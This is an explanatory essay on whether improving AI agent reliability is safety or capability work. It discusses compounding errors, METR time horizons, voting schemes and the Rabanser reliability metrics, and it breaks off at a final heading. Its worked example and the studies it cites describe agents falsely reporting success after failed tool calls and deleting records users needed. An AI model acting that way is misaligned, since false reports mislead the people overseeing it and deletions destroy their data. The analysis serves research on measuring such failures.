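# Whether making AI agents more reliable counts as safety work or capability work

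## What reliability, capability and safety mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, calling software tools and acting on the results. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and keep records. Agents sometimes misread a request and repeat the error in every later step, report doing things they never did, or occasionally delete something the user wanted to keep. Many researchers work on making such mistakes rarer and less damaging, and people disagree about what to call that work. It looks like AI safety research because fewer mistakes mean less harm. But it also makes agents easier to sell and able to work longer without supervision, so it looks like capability research, the ordinary business of building more powerful AI.

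Agents are now common enough in offices for the question to matter in practice. On December 2, Salesforce (2026), which sells software for managing customer records, announced a product with OpenAI that lets sales staff update those records by voice and hand further work to agents that can run around the clock. EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026) reports that the company's agents and AI features handled 7.2 billion tasks in one quarter, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period. Those totals include simpler features, so the number handled by agents is lower but unknown. In a survey of 1,667 senior executives that IBM and Oxford Economics ran between April and June, 48% said that agents act across their workflows, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026).

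### One task, step by step

A sales manager might tell an AI agent, "Alder Dental has moved to 14 Quay Street. Update their record, get rid of the duplicate, and email them to confirm." The customer database has three similar entries. The first is for Alder Dental and holds eleven years of orders. The second is also named Alder Dental, but it is nearly empty and somebody created it by accident. The third is for Alder Dental Supplies, a different company.

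The language model at the center of the agent reads text and produces more text, so it cannot open a database itself. Ordinary software around it, called scaffolding, gives it the manager's request and a list of tools for searching, editing and deleting records and for sending email. When the model produces a line in the agreed format, such as a search for "Alder", the scaffolding runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model reads the longer text and produces the next line, perhaps an edit. The scaffolding attempts the edit and adds a confirmation or an error message. This repeats until the model produces a closing message to the manager instead of another tool call.

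The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in much the same way, as models with scaffolding that gives them things like memory and a web browser so that they can pursue goals with far less human help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, defines an agent as a system that plans, adapts and acts on its surroundings "with little to no human oversight". This lack of oversight makes mistakes more serious. If a chatbot gets Alder's address wrong, the manager may catch the mistake on the screen, whereas an agent that gets it wrong has already changed the record.

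Suppose the first search returns all three entries and the agent picks the wrong one, Alder Dental Supplies. Even if it carries out every later step correctly, it will enter the new address in the wrong record, then use the email address on that record to write to a company that has not moved. Longer tasks have more steps where such an error can occur. Researchers call this effect compounding, meaning that the chance of finishing a task falls as the chances of error at each step accumulate.

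Now suppose the agent picks the right record, but the mail server times out. The scaffolding adds an error message to the text, but the model still writes a closing message to the manager saying that Alder Dental has received its confirmation. This can happen because the model can write that an email was sent even if the tool call to send it failed. An agent can also fill in a postcode that appears nowhere in the request, or call a tool that does not exist. All of these are hallucinated actions, meaning actions that an agent bases on invented facts or tools, or reports without having done them.

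Deleting the duplicate can also go wrong in a way that is harder to notice. The agent puts the new address on the nearly empty entry, sends the email, and deletes the other Alder Dental entry as the duplicate. The database now holds one Alder Dental with the correct address, as the manager asked, but eleven years of orders are gone. A checker that tested only for a single entry with the right address would pass this run. This is accidental damage, meaning harm that an agent does while carrying out a legitimate task. Nobody attacked the system, and the agent was not pursuing a goal of its own.

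The example is invented, but agents have failed in similar ways in tests. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated business records for shops, hotels, insurers and office help desks. Agents changed the wrong record, carried on as if a failed action had worked, and reported success when the database was in the wrong state. The paper's automatic checks fail an agent for making an extra change as well as for missing a required one, so they would catch the vanished order history.

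### Capability, success and reliability

General capability is what a model can do across ordinary tasks. Researchers usually estimate it from the model's scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems in subjects such as mathematics, coding and science. Task success rate is more specific to the agent's job. It is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly, and many papers call it accuracy. An agent that gets 90 out of 100 record updates right has a task success rate of 90%.

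Reliability is the hardest of the three terms to define. Bengio and colleagues define it as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. This matches ordinary usage, but it is too broad to settle whether reliability work is safety work or capability work, because every rise in task success then counts as a rise in reliability, as do most improvements in capability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, drawn from aviation, nuclear power and the car industry: how consistently, robustly and predictably an agent behaves, and how limited the harm is when it fails. The paper turns this definition into twelve measures, designed so that an agent cannot score well merely by succeeding more often.

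In the Alder case, a consistent agent treats the same request the same way each time. A robust agent copes when the manager writes "relocated" instead of "moved", or when the database returns its columns in a different order. A predictable agent can recognize when it is likely to be wrong, so it stops and asks when it finds three similar names. Its stated confidence is also calibrated, so when it reports being 80% sure, it is right about 80% of the time. Limiting harm includes keeping mistakes easy to undo. Somebody can quickly restore an entry the agent archived by mistake, but may not be able to recover one it erased.

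In *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to the technical work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare all this to what people mean by a reliable coworker. Such a coworker is usually right, admits when they are unsure, and makes mistakes that others can fix.

Two agents can have the same 90% success rate but differ greatly in reliability. If one fails only on company names with accents, the firm can send those names to a person and leave the rest to the agent. If the other's failures follow no pattern, somebody has to check all of its work, and the firm may gain little from using it. A system can also be reliable with hardly any capability. For example, a twenty-line script that only changes addresses may be extremely dependable.

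So the concepts are distinct, and Rabanser and colleagues rightly say that a more capable agent is not automatically more reliable. In practice they still overlap. An agent that learns to stop and ask which Alder the manager means becomes more predictable and also completes more tasks correctly. People argue about this kind of work, which improves both reliability and capability.

### Broad and narrow safety

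"Safety" has a broad sense that covers any harm from AI. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend this sense in *What Is AI Safety?*, where they count a research project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) gives a similarly broad definition of a safe system, as one that avoids causing unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, even under uncertain conditions. In this broad sense, the lost order history is a minor safety failure, and research that prevents it is safety research.

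Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wording, whether a project counts as safety research depends on its aim. Two teams could write identical code to stop agents deleting records, one to spare customers the loss and the other to win a contract. On a strict reading, only the first team would be doing safety research, which is awkward for anyone who wants to classify the code itself.

In the narrow sense, "safety" covers only catastrophe, deliberate misuse and the loss of human control over AI. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. They distinguish this from unintended behavior by present-day systems. The deleted dental practice is an example of such unintended behavior. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many researchers and organizations profess the broad definition but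 act on something like the narrow one, treating catastrophes from future systems as the field's real subject. They regret this because they think it sidelines work on bias, privacy and misinformation for no good reason, when each effort to reduce harm should be judged on its merits.

Official documents do not consistently adopt either sense. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capability, dropping the bias, privacy, copyright and environmental questions covered in 2025. They kept reliability, which has its own section just before the one on loss of control. Casper and Mindermann restrict their agenda to research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". The word "merely" allows for work that makes AI both more trustworthy and more powerful, and they describe progress on the reliability and security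 of agents in those terms, as "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard".

Rabanser and colleagues list "safety" as one of their four dimensions of reliability, but they use the word only to mean that failures stay limited in severity. They set aside attacks on the agent and whether its values match those of people. A high safety score in their sense suggests that the agent is less likely to do serious damage to a customer database, for example, but it is almost no evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

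### The two positions

Those who count reliability work as safety work can start from harm that is already happening. Agents act on real records and accounts, often with nobody checking, so research that removes errors spares people losses. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long treated dependable behavior as part of safety, and AI should meet the same standard. A reliable agent stops when unsure, reports truthfully what happened, and leaves alone what the user wanted left alone, and these habits matter well beyond office work. If people cannot trust an agent to obey an instruction not to delete a database table, they have little reason to trust it with a more important prohibition. Companies will pay for these habits too, but they can still be part of safety, just as sound engines are part of air safety even though airlines pay for them.

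Those who count it as capability work reply that errors are much of the reason companies limit what agents do. If agents made fewer errors, companies would give them more and longer tasks with fewer checks, so total harm may not fall. A more reliable agent would also be more useful to criminals, and an agent with harmful goals of its own would pursue them more competently. The market already rewards this research well, so calling it safety work uses scarce money and goodwill on something that would have happened anyway. Better agents may also lead to more dangerous systems sooner. The essay *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* tentatively rates better agent design as a net good, but is hesitant about speeding up agents for safety's sake. It expects faster progress on agents to attract investment and says it could leave less time to react to risk.

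Both positions assume that people let agents do more as they come to trust them more, and there is some evidence that trust and permission move together. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on companies that already deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% of respondents either allowed some changes to live systems based on automated tests alone, with no human review, or were preparing to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. That is a suspiciously large drop for one month, and a different mix of respondents could account for part of it. Plumb links the drop to doubts about the tests that companies use to judge reliability. Casper and Mindermann also name reliability as a leading bottleneck to adoption.

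### What depends on the label

Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a field shape what researchers read, whom they work with, and which people the public and politicians treat as experts. Where funding bodies adopt these boundaries, they also shape which research gets support.

Funding decisions show most clearly why the definition of safety matters. Suppose a foundation with a budget for AI safety receives a proposal to halve the rate at which agents corrupt databases. The proposal easily qualifies under the broad definition. A foundation concerned with catastrophe would have to ask whether the work affects catastrophic risk at all, and either kind of foundation might wonder why software companies aren't paying for it themselves. Someone choosing a career to reduce AI risks faces the same question when offered a job on an agent developer's reliability team. Whatever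 its title, the job might prevent a great deal of damage, or it might mostly help the employer ship sooner.

The distinction between safety and capability work also matters when deciding what to publish. Casper and Mindermann observe that competing aircraft makers share safety information, and that sharing some AI safety findings likewise gives away little competitive advantage. Findings about agent reliability fit that model poorly, because dependability is part of what customers pay for. A researcher who finds a way to stop agents from losing track on long tasks could publish it so that everyone's agents do less damage. But if publishing it would mainly make those agents more powerful, that is a reason to withhold it, or at least to think harder first.

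Finally, companies want to present their work in a good light. A company that halves its agent's error rate can truthfully tell its customers so, but whether it can also tell regulators that this was safety work depends on how safety is defined. Critics use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in general capability as progress in safety, and they need a way to tell the two apart to support that accusation.

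## How small error rates add up over long tasks

Suppose an agent has the same chance, p, of getting each step of a task right, a mistake at one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake at another, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then has a p × p chance of getting two steps right and a p^n chance of getting all n steps right, so its chance of finishing falls as the task gets longer.

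The same formula gives the longest task that an agent can finish with a chosen probability of success, s. Setting p^n equal to s and taking logarithms gives n = ln s / ln p. An agent that gets 99% of steps right can therefore finish a task of about 69 steps (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99) half the time. To succeed 80% of the time, it has to be limited to tasks of about 22 steps.

| Chance of getting a step right | Nines | Steps, finishing half the time | Steps, finishing 80% of the time | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
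|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 7 | 2 | below 0.01% |
| 99% | 2 | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 693 | 223 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 4 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99% |

The "nines" in the table are a common measure of reliability. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) gives the number of nines as k = −log10(1 − p), where p is the reliability, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine means a tenth as many errors, and in this model it lets the agent take on tasks about ten times as long.

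A test of single steps hides most of that gain, because going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the score. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula for task length and argue that short tests can make AI progress look slower than it is.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's paper, by contrast, is a guide to reducing existential risk, and the success they care most about is avoiding a permanent catastrophe. Using a similarly simple model, they calculate that one more nine makes civilization last ten times longer on average. So a safety researcher and an agent developer can both ask for more nines, the first to avoid a catastrophe and the second to complete long tasks.

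### What happens in real runs

Real agents break all three assumptions to some degree. In the cleanest test, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so a model could fail only by carrying out the steps incorrectly.

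All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69. The models also became less accurate with each turn, whereas the p^n model assumes constant accuracy.

The two likely reasons were that the model's input was getting longer and that it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate them, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers, making anywhere from none to all of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone lowered it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers. They call this second effect self-conditioning, and suggest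 that it arises because a language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and earlier errors make another error likely.

Larger models coped better with length, but they were still prone to self-conditioning. Models trained to write out their reasoning before answering were not, and their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. They could also complete far more steps in one go. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could complete sums of up to 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the p^n model, these lengths imply about one error in 9,750 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three models date from 2025 and are now well behind the best. Sinha and colleagues also acknowledge that adding up numbers is much simpler than office work.

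*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine mostly small or old models in 10,664 runs of four artificial tasks. A p^n curve fitted better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped sharply. One task required the agent to follow a hidden chain, using a tool to inspect one link at a time. GPT-4o-mini always succeeded with four links but only 20% of the time with eight. This drop is too steep for p^n, under which an agent that completes eight links 20% of the time should complete four only about 45% of the time.

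Across the long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last, which fits what Sinha and colleagues found. Mittal also projects success rates for well-known benchmarks from an average step accuracy of 61%, but those figures are unreliable. One is a 42% success rate at eight steps, although 0.61^8 is about 2%.

How much performance drops on longer tasks also depends on the type of work. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to over two hours, and gave partial credit for finished subtasks. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Merging ten spreadsheets may take a person much longer than merging two without being much harder for an agent.

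The evidence is mixed on whether deleting old text, along with the mistakes in it, reduces new mistakes. It helped with the running totals, but in Mittal's experiments, agents that kept only a short stretch of history and a summary of the current state declined faster than agents that kept everything. The results probably differ because a running total contains everything that matters about the earlier turns, whereas an agent halfway through a complicated job may need to know why it did something twenty steps ago.

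### Clustered errors and recovery

Khanal and colleagues remark that a confused agent tends to stay confused, so its errors come in clusters, and they take this as a reason to expect steeper decline on long tasks. But clustering makes a flawless run more likely, because the same number of mistakes falls in fewer runs. Take a task of 100 steps and an average error rate of 1%. If the errors are independent, 37% of runs are flawless. Now suppose that the agent misreads the task in one run out of ten and gets 10% of its steps wrong in that run, but makes no errors in the other nine. The average error rate is still 1%, but 90% of runs are flawless.

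Self-conditioning raises the average number of errors per run. It begins only after the agent has made a mistake, so it cannot make a flawless run less likely, but it does make a bad run worse and harder to recover from.

Khanal and colleagues also tried to count the runs in which an agent completely loses track of its task, which they call meltdowns. Their software flagged a meltdown when the mix of tools in an agent's last five calls suddenly became more varied. The strongest models had the highest rates, up to 19%, which the researchers attributed to more ambitious strategies. The measure is crude, because it would miss an agent stuck repeating a single call and might flag one that changed its approach for a good reason.

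The p^n model also assumes that no error can be repaired, which often makes it too pessimistic. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten errors before they matter. Only 0.1% of steps then ruin the task, so its effective reliability per step is 99.9% rather than 99%. The length of task it can complete half the time rises from 69 steps to 693.

The agents in Mittal's tests rarely recovered once they had gone wrong. However, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read through failed runs by older and newer models and found that the newer ones were much better at adapting after a mistake, while the older ones tended to repeat whatever had just failed. An agent can correct Alder Dental's address after getting it wrong, but some mistakes can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong company.

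### Time horizons

Outside artificial tasks, it is rarely clear how many steps a task has. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, instead measure a task's length by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task several times and fits a curve to the agent's success rate against human time. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can do rather than how long the agent works, since the agent is usually several times faster than a person.

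In March 2025, the best agent's horizon was about an hour, and Kwa, West and colleagues found that horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months. METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January and then estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest figures, from November. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

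The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's earlier data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

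Progress is also less impressive on tasks where nobody can check the answer automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

### Does an agent have a half-life?

The p^n model also applies when task length is measured in human time, if an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work. The hazard rate is the chance that an agent fails at a given moment if it has not failed already. Ord (2025) showed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant hazard rate fitted METR's first data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. If the hazard rate is constant, each agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half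 the time. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

Under this model, the task length an agent can manage 80% of the time should be about a third of its 50% horizon, and the 99% length about a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered that close enough given the noise. Across AI models, though, Kwa, West and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so the constant rate already seemed to overstate agents' success on short tasks.

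Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve, whose parameter k is 1 if the hazard rate is constant and below 1 if it falls. k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and was 0.37 for humans. Agents seemed to become less likely to fail the further they got into a task.

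This conflicts with the evidence from Mittal and from Sinha and colleagues, whose models got worse as they went along. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, offers a way to reconcile these findings by noting that METR's curve combines tasks of different difficulty, which alone can make the hazard rate appear to fall. Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard, and that it has a 95% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 25% chance for each hour of a hard one. Its overall success rate is 60% on one-hour tasks and 48% on two-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate and equally difficult tasks, the second figure would be 36%. The agent's hazard rate therefore appears to fall in the second hour, although it stayed constant on every task.

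METR's results contain this sort of mixture. METR tested a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on tasks of about that length. The agent always succeeded on a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao uses repeated runs to test whether the hazard rate is constant. If it is, an agent should succeed twice in a row on one-hour tasks as often as it succeeds once on two-hour tasks. In the example above, both figures are 48%. If the agent does better on the two short runs, the hazard rate must be rising. Zhao made this comparison with tens of thousands of METR's runs and found no model with clear signs of a falling hazard rate. For the five leading models in the older data, the rate appeared to rise. In the newer data, that result disappears when the analysis includes only tasks that people were timed completing. The finding of a rising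 rate also depends on treating a long task as a short one that goes on for longer, when long tasks may be harder for an agent minute for minute.

Compounding may not be the right explanation. The essay *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats an attempt at a task more like a chess match, with the task's length as the opponent's strength. In the simplest version, an agent with a horizon of h succeeds on a task of length t with probability h / (h + t), so it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. This matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet very well, and the formula doesn't involve a chain of steps.

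These disagreements hardly affect the 50% horizon, but they matter a lot to anyone who needs an agent to succeed nearly every time. With a constant hazard rate, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about 23 minutes. If k were 0.6, those tasks would have to be less than a minute and a half long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain, even though much useful work requires 99% reliability. METR does not publish them because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

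### Splitting a task and voting on each step

Developers can reduce errors per step without a better model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes at least 1,048,575 moves. A model working through it alone usually fails with more than five or six disks.

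The MAKER system makes a fresh call to the model for every move. The prompt contains a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. MAKER repeats the call several times, counts each answer as a vote, and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. It discards answers that are very long or in the wrong format, because these are often signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

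If each answer is right with chance p and there is one rival wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with chance p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k), where k is the lead in votes needed to win. If p is 99%, an agent without voting has practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. A lead of three votes raises the chance to about 34%, and a lead of four raises it to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks remain affordable. Meyerson and colleagues ran MAKER on GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, with a lead of three, and it solved the whole puzzle without an error.

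Voting works only if the model's mistakes on any one step are fairly independent. If it tends to make the same wrong move each time, more votes will only confirm the mistake. Meyerson and colleagues checked for this by running the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, and found no step that it got wrong both times. In the full run, one difficult step still took 18 rounds of voting.

How often the votes take place also matters. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting barely increased the number of steps a model could carry out, probably because each vote covered the result of many steps. In MAKER's formulas, the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps between votes, because the chance that several long answers agree exactly becomes tiny.

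Most office work does not divide into steps so neatly. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step, and they acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. A request to tidy up a customer database comes with no such list of steps. If the manager's message is ambiguous, most of the votes may go to the wrong Alder. METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only in light of earlier attempts, so the work is hard to hand out one step at a time. Still, MAKER got a million correct steps without making the underlying model more capable, which makes it a useful test case for separating safety work from capability work.

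### A measure of capability and of danger

On the constant-rate model, an agent's horizon is ln 2 divided by its hazard rate, so the only way to double the horizon is to halve the failure rate. The rise from one hour to 27 would mean that the chance of failing in an hour's worth of human work fell from about 50% to about 2.5%. If Ord's original picture is even roughly right, making agents less error-prone at each step increases their capability by the field's best-known measure. The link is looser on the chess-match picture, because a model might get better at hard tasks as a whole without making fewer mistakes along the way, but fewer mistakes would still raise its score.

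METR tracks time horizons largely because it is worried about them. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes its capability research as a search for better predictors of "capabilities which could lead to loss of control", and METR prioritizes testing models when the results will inform judgments about the risks of autonomous AI. An agent that can complete 27 hours of skilled work could also spend that long on something its developers never wanted. Halving an agent's error rate therefore makes it a better product and also raises its score on one of the main measures of danger.

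An agent can become more reliable in ways that METR's time horizon does not measure, such as getting much better at limiting damage or at knowing when to stop. METR scores its tasks by whether the agent completes them, so a typo that breaks a program and a command that wipes a disk both count as one failure. An agent that stops because it is unsure scores no higher than one that guesses wrong.

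## Measuring reliability separately from task success

Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks five times each. Agent A solves the same 80 tasks in every run and fails the same 20. Agent B has an 80% chance of solving any task on any run. Both have a task success rate of 80%, so a benchmark that runs each task once would give them about the same score.

Running each task several times distinguishes the two agents. Researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task with chance p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k, the same compounding formula as before but applied to whole runs instead of steps. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. With five attempts, agent A scores 80% on both measures, while agent B scores 99.97% on pass@5 and only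 33% on pass^5.

pass@k suits a programmer who can test five candidate fixes and keep one that works. pass^k suits a help desk, where five attempts at the same request are five different customers. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies pass^k to agents that operate a computer and examines three reasons for a low score: randomness in the model and its surroundings, ambiguous instructions, and plans that change from run to run.

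A seems more reliable because a firm can learn to work around its failures, but B is easier to improve. If the firm runs B five times on each task and takes the majority result, B will be right about 94% of the time, while A will stay at 80%. This only works if the firm can compare the results before they take effect, so it would help with finding Alder Dental's postcode but not with deleting its record.

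### Four dimensions and their formulas

Rabanser and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt so far to measure this kind of difference. They released the first version of their paper in February 2026 and have since revised it for the International Conference on Machine Learning. Each of their twelve measures runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Four of the measures cover consistency. One of them, outcome consistency, gives each task a score of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of successes over several runs. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Four successes in five runs give 0.36. The agent's score is the average over its tasks.

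Two more measures compare the actions the agent took in different runs. Suppose that in one run the agent searches for Alder Dental, edits the record, sends the email and deletes the duplicate, and in another it searches, deletes, edits and emails. It used the same mix of actions both times, so its consistency of distribution is 1. For consistency of sequence, Rabanser and colleagues count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of actions into the other, divide by the length of the longer list, and subtract the result from 1. Here, two changes are needed and each list has four actions, so the score is 0.5. The last consistency measure covers resources such as time and money. It is e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of the amount used divided by its mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the score is about 0.61.

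Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing an agent's success rate under some disturbance by its ordinary success rate, and they cap the result at 1. An agent whose success rate falls from 80% to 60% when users rephrase their requests scores 0.75. They calculate this separately for rephrased requests, faults in tools, and changes in the environment, such as a database that returns dates in a new format.

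Predictability has three measures, all based on the agent's stated confidence. Calibration is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success came with higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it failed. The Brier score, which combines calibration and discrimination, is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and outcome.

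The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance that the agent breaks a rule and the average severity of its violations.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Only the Brier score counts toward predictability. The overall score excludes safety because good results on the other measures could hide a rare disaster in the average.

### How they tested agents

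The first version covered 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The revised version covers 15, released between early 2024 and May 2026. Rabanser and colleagues ran them on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. In τ-bench (tau-bench), the agent deals with a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. Another team had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, which means each task counts for almost four percentage points.

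They ran each task five times. Where possible, they set the model's temperature to zero to minimize randomness in how it picks its next word. Results still varied, because the calculations on a busy server don't come out exactly the same every time. Users can't change the temperature of reasoning models, so those ran on their default settings.

GPT-4o wrote five rephrased versions of each task, with the kinds of typos and abbreviations a real user might include. Rephrasing by a model can change the meaning slightly. In one of the paper's examples, produced at a different setting, a traveler's three checked bags become three bags, so an agent that books the wrong number of checked bags may not have misread the request.

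The faults may also have been milder than the 20% fault rate suggests. The test software triggers a fault, such as a timeout, on 20% of tool calls. In the published pseudocode, it then retries the call up to three times, with successive chances of recovery of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it returns an error. If the experiment ran that way, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) returned an error to the agent.

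After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o read the records of the runs and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

### What they found

Success rates rose steeply over the 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

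Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. In late November 2026, the newest model it included was Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May, so the results don't cover today's best agents. Across the 15 agents, outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents were better at choosing the same mix of actions each time (0.77 to 0.90) than at taking them in the same order (0.58 to 0.78).

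In the robustness tests, the median agent succeeded just as often when its tools had faults, though this is less impressive if few faults reached it. It kept 96% of its successes when the environment changed and 87% when users rephrased their requests. Rabanser and colleagues find it odd that agents handle technical failures but have trouble with changes in wording. Rephrasing did more harm on GAIA, probably because an agent that misreads an open-ended question can start a completely different search, whereas the airline system leaves few ways to go wrong.

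Calibration has improved considerably in newer models, especially Anthropic's, but discrimination has stagnated or worsened on GAIA. On τ-bench, most agents' confidence was no better than chance at picking out their successes. Newer agents' confidence can often be used to estimate how many tasks they will get wrong, but it is a poor guide to which ones.

Whether agents are overconfident or underconfident can depend on the task. All the agents were overconfident on τ-bench. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applied some of the same measures to five agents whose task was to reproduce scientific results from a paper's code. Those agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. Their confidence fell as they ran into more error messages, although the number of error messages was unrelated to whether they succeeded. GPT-5.2, which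 was in both studies, was overconfident on τ-bench and underconfident when reproducing results.

Safety improved too. The newest models broke far fewer rules, and incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation.

Larger models generally did better on calibration, robustness and safety, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a problem. That is plausible, but there are two simpler explanations. Many of the strongest models were reasoning models, which ran at their default temperature while others ran at zero. The formula for outcome consistency also gives a high score to an agent that fails every time. The least successful agent in the tracker's table, with a success rate of 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80. The least consistent agent succeeds 50.3%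 of the time, and the formula most easily produces low scores near that rate.

The slow growth in overall reliability is also partly due to the scale. An agent that fails five tasks out of six still scores 0.69 for overall reliability, and the best agent scores 0.87. Success rates in the same table range from 16.7% to 80%. Reliability scores have much less room to vary, so their trend line was likely to look flatter.

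### Is consistency independent of success?

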